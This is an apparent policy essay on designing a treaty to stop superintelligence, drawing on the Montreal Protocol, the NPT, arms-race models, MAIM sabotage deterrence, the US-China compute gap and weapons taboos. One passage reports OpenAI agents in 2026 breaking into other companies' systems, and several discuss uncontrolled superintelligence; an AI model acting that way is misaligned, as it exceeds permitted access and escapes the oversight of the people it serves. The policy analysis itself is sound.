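In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher names the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for an AI treaty. This 1987 agreement phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every party has to stop using them eventually, but Article 5 gave a developing country ten extra years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. Later amendments required rich countries to give up CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from some essential uses.

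China and India, the largest developing countries, wanted more than the delay. They stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund, and then joined in 1991 and 1992. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of re-equipping a refrigerator factory. It has approved more than $4 billion of projects. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and nobody may start proceedings against it until the parties have met to consider the case.

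Negotiators could not safely delay a ban on superintelligence itself for any country. A country that used CFCs for a few more years did slightly more damage to an ozone layer that could recover, whereas a single uncontrolled superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Negotiators could, however, delay the lower ceiling for countries with few AI chips per person. For some years, these countries could train models in monitored facilities, up to the level of models already free to download. This delay could build on the draft's exception for training runs that the technical body considers safe. The new models would add little danger, since equally capable ones would already be public. But the projects would give more countries large data centres and experienced engineers, which would shorten breakout time if one of them later left the treaty.

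A fund would carry over better, although it would have to pay for different things. Accountants can work out the cost of converting a refrigerator factory because substitutes for CFCs exist, but superintelligence has no substitute, and nobody can calculate what a country loses by never building it. Leicht's $500 billion for a single frontier project is also more than a hundred times what the Montreal fund has approved in over three decades. An AI fund could more usefully pay for what countries need to benefit from existing systems. The World Bank lists these needs as electricity, connectivity and skills, according to Dunya News, and a ban would not have to restrict any of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for voluntary financing of this kind in 2025, along with equitable access to computing power, according to a United Nations transcript.

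The Chemical Weapons Convention offers less. Its Article XI gives parties the right to exchange chemicals, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, bars them from keeping trade restrictions incompatible with the convention, and calls on them to review their export rules. It provides no money and sets no deadline. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, has coordinated its own export controls on chemicals that could be used in weapons. Its members say the controls serve the convention, while Iran and other developing countries have long argued that the controls violate Article XI.

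An AI treaty could copy the wording of Article XI almost unchanged, but this would probably lead to the same dispute, because the same chips can run a hospital's model and train a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues propose a presumption in favour of chip sales between parties, which is stronger than anything in Article XI. But their rule on chip-making equipment would write into the treaty a power for the United States and China much like that of the Australia Group.

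The Montreal fund also gives poorer countries power over how it spends the money. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority in each group. A similar committee could run an AI fund and decide which countries qualified for a later ceiling. The United States and China might accept that more readily than a larger Executive Council, because they would keep their vetoes over the limits themselves. But those limits are the rules that Mottley and Kayikwamba Wagner most want to help write.

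## Would the privileged states in a tiered treaty keep racing each other?

A tiered treaty could let the United States and China keep racing towards superintelligence, and if they did, even a generous share of the benefits would do little for Barbados. The treaty would stop new states from entering the race, but unless negotiators added limits for the states already in it, each of those could lawfully go as fast as it liked. A treaty without those limits would suit a racing state, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as one that avoids any rule that would slow its own AI development and tries to slow its competitors.

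### Warheads after 1968

The NPT did not end the race between the superpowers. When states signed it in 1968, the United States had just under 30,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had roughly 9,000. By 1986 the Soviet Union had more than 40,000. The world total peaked that year at about 70,300, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure reproduced in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. The American stockpile fell from a peak of 31,255 in 1967 to 22,217 by late 1989, but the United States kept competing. It retired older weapons while fitting many of its long-range missiles with several warheads each.

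According to *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013), countries had built some 125,000 warheads by 2013, about 97% of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. A treaty that stopped every other country from building warheads would have prevented only about 3% of them.

The numbers fell through separate agreements. The SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on them, so both sides added warheads. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and in the same year the two presidents each promised, without a treaty, to withdraw most short-range weapons. By September 2009 the American stockpile was down to 5,113 warheads. New START,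 signed in 2010, capped deployed long-range weapons at 1,550 a side. SIPRI attributed the continuing decline in 2014 mainly to New START and unilateral cuts by the two countries. Article VI of the NPT may have added some pressure, but the deep cuts began only as the Cold War was ending.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep to its terms for another year, but President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that the US and Russian arsenals had no legally binding limits for the first time in decades.

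In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep American cuts would be "a hard thing". China has consistently refused to negotiate cuts with Washington and Moscow, on the grounds that both have far more warheads than it does, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening.

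SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* now counts about 12,187 warheads worldwide, with roughly 5,000 each in Russia and the United States. The number in military stockpiles rose over the past year from about 9,614 to 9,745, although the total, which includes retired weapons awaiting dismantlement, fell by 54. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists had already said in 2025 that the era of reductions was ending.

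### Why racers cut corners

An AI race could be dangerous even if nobody used the result as a weapon, because a developer in a hurry may skip precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

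c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

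Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, the difference between s and s(1 − e). But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs a slightly greater risk, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

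se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The result changes if all the teams can see one another's capability. Say the most capable team is ahead of its nearest rival by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the rival has to drop its own safety just below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e). It will therefore stay behind as long as

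s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake, so it sets its level of care at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between them. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

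| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for a real race, so the direction of the effects is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and knowing nothing about any team's capability is never more dangerous than knowing something. Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk too, but it can raise it when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, two teams run a 3% risk and five run 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

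### What this means for tiers

If the United States and China are already first and second, and everyone knows everyone's capability, a treaty that excludes France and India does not change the risk. The leader's safety then depends only on the gap between first and second place, which the treaty leaves the same. The table does show lower risk with two racers than with five, in every column and at both levels of enmity. But when capabilities are known, five teams are more dangerous than two because, with more random draws, somebody is more likely to be close behind the leader. An earlier example, in which each builder ran a fixed 5% risk, overstated the benefit of exclusion because it left out the effect of competition on how careful each builder is.

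Exclusion would still help if the leaders were unsure who was close behind them, or if a country now in fifth place might later catch up. Reducing hostility between the two leaders could help more. In the last column of the table, going from five fully hostile teams to two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, and halving the enmity between those two lowers it to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Washington and Beijing could agree to share the gains from whichever system came first, but the NPT has no similar provision for its five nuclear-weapon states.

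A treaty that permits two states would also leave more than two competitors in the race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies, and an American developer's closest rival may be in the same city. A tiered treaty wouldn't stop that competition unless each privileged government restrained its own companies.

### How much should rivals know?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Its model has two states and a number m for the race's decisiveness, which is how reliably the better performer wins. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50.

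A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Openness is safer than secrecy when luck matters a lot, but in a simulation with high enmity, it became more dangerous once m, the decisiveness of the race, passed about 6. The risk also rises if the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. AI is probably closer to this case, since both countries would be training and running powerful systems long before either had won.

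Emery-Xu, Park and Trager illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Ignorance can explain those 40 missiles, but the United States kept building for years after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

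They count the NPT as a low-risk case because states such as Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind and saw no point in racing. By the same reasoning, the treaty should have done least to stop a race between two superpowers that were nearly level, which fits the warhead numbers.

A wide gap between rivals does not make a race safer in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when a state would use a new technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. In their model, a laggard that has little capability or is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager report that in an earlier version of this work, a wider gap made a race riskier when hostility was high. A weak and desperate rival may gamble because it has no better way to win.

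Fear of disaster may not be enough to slow the leaders. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players can race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. A state that expects its rival to build a dangerous system anyway gains little safety by holding back, because a catastrophe that began abroad would reach it too. Only an agreement that stopped both states would change that calculation, so a treaty that restrained only third parties would not slow the race between them.

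These results complicate the case for inspections between the leading AI states. If inspectors showed that the two were nearly tied, and the treaty let both continue, each might respond by cutting back on safety. Inspections would be much less dangerous under a treaty that capped what both could build, because a state that found it was slightly behind could not lawfully speed up.

### Would the leaders sabotage each other?

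Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that either leading state would let the other race all the way to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival because the rival could either use it to dominate others or lose control of it. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each side would expect this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

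Sabotage could begin with spies and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could attack a data centre's power supply or eventually bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, since data centres are large and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they propose that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and open some of them to each other's inspection.

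Critics have questioned the nuclear comparison, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack first, in peacetime, against a nuclear-armed rival that may claim it was only training a chatbot. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

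The attacker also needs to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that satellites can find a data centre but not an improved algorithm, so a state might miss the decisive advance or bomb a harmless project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that both sides would need a clear red line, set early enough to leave time for a response. A red line set at the point where AI is already improving itself may be too late.

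Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect information or an exact red line. They argue that governments can spy on AI companies and that nuclear threats have always been somewhat ambiguous too. This is a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but it is less convincing about timing. A nuclear power can still retaliate after misreading its rival, whereas a state that notices a superintelligence too late may be unable to respond.

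Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, could restrain the upper tier of a treaty if both leading states understood which projects would provoke an attack. But they would first have to agree on what neither of them may build. They would then be accepting the central rule of an equal ban between themselves, with sabotage in place of ordinary enforcement.

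### How close is China?

Both the race models and the threat of sabotage depend on how far apart the two leaders are. By one measure the gap is very wide. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

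Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, so choosing a different site would barely change the comparison. The gap won't close soon, either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects the equivalent of 141,000 H100s there in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, partly because of a shortage of fast memory chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to keep increasing the computation it gets from each gigabyte.

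Chinese companies also use computing power outside China. In 2026 they rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, more than twelve times the capacity of Horinger, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Russian trade site ServerNews. The US government is trying to stop these rentals. In November it and American AI companies moved against rented chips, smuggled chips and the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*.

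The gap between finished models is much narrower. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six, and Mallaby put it at about six. Both figures are rough, but they are far below what the hardware alone would suggest. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a 14-fold difference in computing power equals about 2.4 years of progress. Rented chips, borrowed outputs and published research have probably offset much of the hardware gap.

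So American leaders can see the same rival as years behind or months behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who sees a wide gap can take more precautions. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that the United States cannot pause because China won't suggests that Washington does not think its lead is wide enough to do so, even with 14 times the computing power in its largest data centre.

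A tiered treaty could also make the race closer. If China demanded looser chip controls as a condition of joining, it could gain computing power quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million exported H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Unless the treaty limited both the United States and China, this concession might leave each of them with less time for safety.

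### Danger from the permitted states

The NPT could survive an arms race between its privileged members because a warhead does harm only when someone uses it or has an accident with it. The superpowers' build-up peaked 18 years after they signed the treaty, and they still had time to negotiate reductions. Each could also hope to deter the other from using its weapons.

A superintelligence that its makers could not control might cause a catastrophe simply by running, whatever they intended. Deterrence works on governments that want to survive, so it would not restrain a system that no government commanded. If loss of control is the main danger, a tiered treaty would leave the privileged states, its most likely source, free to continue development.

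The nuclear age had one similar moment, during the Manhattan Project, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount, the calculations showed this was improbable, though some physicists stayed worried until after the first test in 1945. The United States had pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and a tiered treaty would leave the decision to go ahead with the two governments most afraid of losing the race.

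## Can stigma hold a universal ban together?

A government that fears losing the race needs a strong reason to obey an equal ban. Self-interest may not provide one, if Emery-Xu and colleagues are right that major powers give up important weapons only when they have substitutes. But scholars of weapons taboos think a weapon can become so disreputable that governments leave it alone even when it would help them win, and that a universal ban helps create that stigma.

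### How a weapon becomes unthinkable

The political scientists Richard Price, who studied chemical weapons, and Nina Tannenwald, who studied nuclear ones, did much to develop this theory. Their *Norms and Deterrence* starts with cases that fear of retaliation cannot explain. In the Second World War, the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers entrenched in the caves of Pacific islands, although gas would have worked very well there and Japan posed no threat of retaliating in kind. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons, yet it used none in the Korean War or in the crises over Berlin and Dien Bien Phu.

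A taboo develops in stages. Once a rule forbids everyone to use a weapon, anyone who uses it has to deny it or find an excuse, and risks losing allies and public support. Armed forces that never expect permission to use the weapon stop buying it and training with it. Eventually officials stop considering its use. By 1939 the taboo on gas had reached the armed forces. Historians attribute the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War partly to threats of retaliation and partly to armies being unprepared for it. Price and Tannenwald add that they were unprepared largely because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon.

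The excuses governments make for breaking a taboo are a sign of how strong it has become. When Germany released chlorine in the First World War, it argued openly that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. An American senator said much the same when he opposed the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against chemical warfare. Iraq, which used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, never made that argument. It didn't admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against it.

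Nuclear weapons might easily have become ordinary. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) quotes the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff predicting in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept their use. She defines the nuclear taboo as a shared belief that nobody may use these weapons first, which is different from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The American government resisted this belief for years because it wanted to rely on the weapons for its security, while protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations promoted it. Each new treaty or UN forum added a place where a government would have to defend a nuclear strike.

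If she is right, campaigners can begin to stigmatise a technology while the leading states still oppose them. But a taboo does not bind every official. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against Japan. Dolan (2013) analyses his thinking in *Unthinkable and Tragic* and argues that a taboo can stop restraining a person when it conflicts with another norm. Marshall presumably felt a duty to save his own soldiers. An official who believed that only an American superintelligence could protect Americans from a Chinese one would face a similar conflict.

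### Can a weapon be both illegitimate and lawful?

Supporters of the TPNW, the equal ban on nuclear weapons, think tiers weaken stigma. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and those states call them essential to their security. Any other government that wants the bomb can ask why only some countries should be ashamed of having it. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, describe the TPNW as a "daring act of self-empowerment" by states without nuclear weapons, which wrote a disarmament treaty without the states that have them. Tannenwald acknowledges that the nuclear prohibition falls short of a full taboo, partly because the NPT allows the five to own the weapons and prepare to use them.

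The history of chemical weapons supports the argument. The first international ban, adopted at The Hague in 1899, applied only in wars between the countries that had accepted it, which saw themselves as civilised. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and claimed that the Ethiopians did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same distinction from the other side, telling critics that they lived "on a civilized continent" and saw things differently. An exception for some people gave both governments an excuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) removed that exception by binding every party in every war.

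But the nuclear taboo also persisted for decades under a tiered treaty. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) even credits the NPT with establishing the taboo, because governments that consider defying the treaty face international shame. Distinguishing the use of nuclear weapons from their ownership makes the two views easier to reconcile. The taboo on first use applies equally to all nine nuclear-armed states, while the NPT's tiers concern ownership, which has carried much less stigma.

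That separation would be hard to maintain for superintelligence, because if people cannot control such a system, building it may be enough to cause the disaster. A tiered treaty that licensed two states to build superintelligence would therefore have to stigmatise an act it allowed. A treaty that let those two states continue with frontier AI but banned superintelligence for everyone would avoid this problem.

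However, an equal rule does little by itself if the states it most needs to restrain reject it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons says that the TPNW has "outlawed" nuclear weapons. *The TPNW enters into force* (de Champchesnel, 2021) counters that the treaty binds only its members, all of which had already renounced these weapons under the NPT. Any effect on the nine nuclear-armed states would have to come mainly through opinion.

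### What happened after Syria used gas?

Price (2013) argues in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that a norm can remain valid after a violation, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Two months later, Price argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons. The Syrian government and its opponents both denied using them. Foreign governments had largely tolerated Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s and had done little about some 100,000 deaths from other weapons in Syria, but now they threatened to act, and Syria joined the CWC and agreed to give up its chemical arsenal. Price told BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that governments that refused to admit using gas had strengthened the idea that its use was abnormal.

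E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists reasons for doubt: the United States, France and Britain never carried out the strikes they had discussed after Ghouta, the UN Security Council could not agree on how to assign responsibility, and prosecutions seemed unlikely. Price's judgement also came too early, because Syrian forces used chemical weapons repeatedly after their government had joined the convention, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States responded to that attack with missiles, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after an attack on Douma. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* describes the weapons returning in war, terrorism and state assassinations after a few decades of relative non-use.

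So the taboo gave governments more reason not to use gas, but not enough to stop one that was fighting for its survival. It has worked better on other governments, since nearly all states remain in the convention and none of them defends chemical warfare. Price also considers chemical weapons less catastrophic than nuclear or biological ones, which gives the world a chance to respond to a violation and reinforce the rule. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond, so a taboo on building one would have to prevent the first violation.

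### Would the public punish a violation?

Governments decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but condemnation hurts them less if their own voters approve. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), an influential survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. People judged a nuclear strike mostly by how well it would work, and few treated it as unthinkable.

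*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) gave 2,957 American adults a story about a ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win but could end sooner with a nuclear strike. In the main comparison, researchers varied how many American soldiers would die if the fighting continued and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians.

| American deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million civilians |
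|---|---|---|
| No figure given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

The available alternatives mattered too. Among people who had first considered only the larger strike, 27.6% chose it, and 40.0% chose one of the two strikes once a smaller one was added. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Still, about 70% of all the choices in the study were for continuing the ground war. Most respondents rejected nuclear weapons, but many of the rest would accept their use if the terms were good enough.

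Surveys in the United States and India, described by their author in Lawfare, found that 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, which probably increased support.

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) provides better evidence for taboos. In the study, 1,046 American adults read descriptions of military strikes that varied at random in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Expected deaths had the largest effect on their preferences, but weapon type mattered even when the other factors were equal. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a more acceptable weapon even when it would kill more civilians or be less effective.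 This is a problem for anyone who hopes to stigmatise AI, because cyberattacks, which resemble AI more than the other weapons do, were the most acceptable.

Survey respondents do not have to act on their answers, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises this line of research as theoretically flawed. Tannenwald's taboo is held by the international community as a whole, including its institutions, so a president who asked for a nuclear strike would face objections from allies and officials that a survey respondent does not. But the surveys do suggest that public revulsion cannot be relied on to stop leaders from using nuclear weapons.

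Governments can also turn people against a treaty. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) showed 1,219 Americans criticisms of the TPNW. Official arguments that the treaty would harm security or existing institutions increased opposition the most, but they hardly changed how many people disliked nuclear weapons. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main result from the original data and found no coding errors. A president who called an AI treaty a globalist scheme might likewise reduce support for it without making anyone less afraid of superintelligence.

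### Why did five states leave the landmine ban?

For years the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty was the best example of a stigma that influenced countries outside a treaty. The United States never joined, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country stopped making anti-personnel mines, used them only in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the kind the treaty bans until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

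Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how some members of the Mine Ban Treaty saw anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five countries border Russia, which, like China and the United States, never joined the treaty. Delval and Rogers (2026) note in *Legality and Reality* that Finland and Poland had ratified it only in 2012. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Finland now plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production to start in 2028.

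These five states left openly, whereas governments that use poison gas deny it. They announced their decision, followed the treaty's exit procedure and gave Russia as their reason. More than 100 Nobel laureates and at least 22 of the treaty's parties expressed concern, but the parties' annual meeting expressed only "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered that too weak. Even MAG, a charity that clears mines, acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbours. Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw during a war, declared that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

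In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the limits on where American forces may use mines, so the stigma lost some of its effect on the United States as well.

*The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. A lack of victims therefore does not explain why states left the treaty. The stigma has survived in the roughly 160 states that remain, but most of them are far from Russia and risk little by giving up mines. It failed where a hostile neighbour had the weapon and had never accepted the rule. If either the United States or China stayed outside a ban on superintelligence, the other would have the same excuse for leaving, and its allies would probably be just as sympathetic.

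### Can people learn to abhor something that does not exist?

Superintelligence is hard to stigmatize because it has no victims, so campaigners have no photographs like those of civilians choking on gas. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into other companies' systems, which gave campaigners a real example of lost control, but the harm was too abstract to horrify many people.

There may also be no clear moment when superintelligence arrives. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm because the first nuclear strike since 1945 would immediately put everyone in a new world. By contrast, when OpenAI's president suggested that a new model might count as AGI, people kept using it as an ordinary product. If companies approach superintelligence through a series of slightly better models, nobody will know which release to condemn.

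AI is also profitable and familiar. McNamara thinks a treaty that stigmatised especially dangerous AI has merit in theory, but points out that AI is spread throughout society, unlike nuclear weapons, and is fairly easy to copy. These problems may not prevent a taboo. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, yet hardly anyone defends chlorine as a weapon, because the chemical taboo concerns what people do with the substance. Commercial uses do not always undermine a taboo either. Price and Tannenwald observe that attempts to develop nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes failed despite their practical applications. But superintelligence promises far greater profits, and its builders would sincerely describe it as a medical and scientific tool, which nobody can say about a chlorine attack.

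Supporters of a prohibition do have a base to build on. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans backed a conditional halt, and the Statement's varied signatories include religious leaders. One of them, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, uses the language of a taboo in Hardin's press release, calling the creation of such machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Another evangelical signatory, Walter Kim, objects more cautiously to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters".

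Most of this support is conditional. The Statement would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public agreed, whereas a taboo forbids something whether or not it is safe. Tannenwald describes a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. Military thinkers held that the technology was neutral and that what mattered was how people used it, while their opponents held that any use was wrong. The opponents' view prevailed, but many signatories of the Statement are closer to the military thinkers' view. The nuclear surveys also suggest that the 64% could fall if pollsters asked what people would want if China were about to build superintelligence first.

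Religious condemnation has failed before. Allison and colleagues recount that in 1139 a church council called the crossbow "hateful to God" and forbade its use against Christians. Armies kept using crossbows for centuries. Like the 1899 ban, this one was flawed because it protected only some people.

AI companies may be helping their critics without meaning to. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in Britain and the United States exaggerated how powerful gas was because they wanted to win tariffs and keep military departments open. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening predictions, and the campaign helped put a ban on the agenda. AI developers also advertise how powerful their systems will become, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell cited their own warnings of human extinction when he endorsed the Statement.

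### Bans that came before the weapon

States have sometimes banned a technology before anyone had used it. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. Delegates accepted it largely because they did not think it mattered. It did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, which Germany began by releasing chlorine from cylinders rather than shells. But Price and Tannenwald believe that the later bans would probably have failed without the declaration, because it let diplomats in the 1920s present them as repeating an existing rule. The declaration was therefore useful mainly after it had been broken, and a ban on superintelligence cannot rely on being useful in that way.

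A ban on blinding lasers has gone better. In 1995 states adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined. Armies gave up only a minor way of injuring soldiers, because the protocol still let them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damaged someone's eyes by accident.

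Human cloning is closer to superintelligence in one respect, because people were revolted by it before it had harmed anyone. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. That November the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, declared that nobody should be permitted to clone human beings for reproduction. Many countries have made it a crime, and no one has confirmed the birth of a human clone. States disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, so they never agreed on a binding UN treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34.

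These two cases suggest that stigma can work without a disaster like Hiroshima. They are weaker evidence that it can overcome military and commercial incentives, since a cloned child would give no country a military advantage and few companies a profit.

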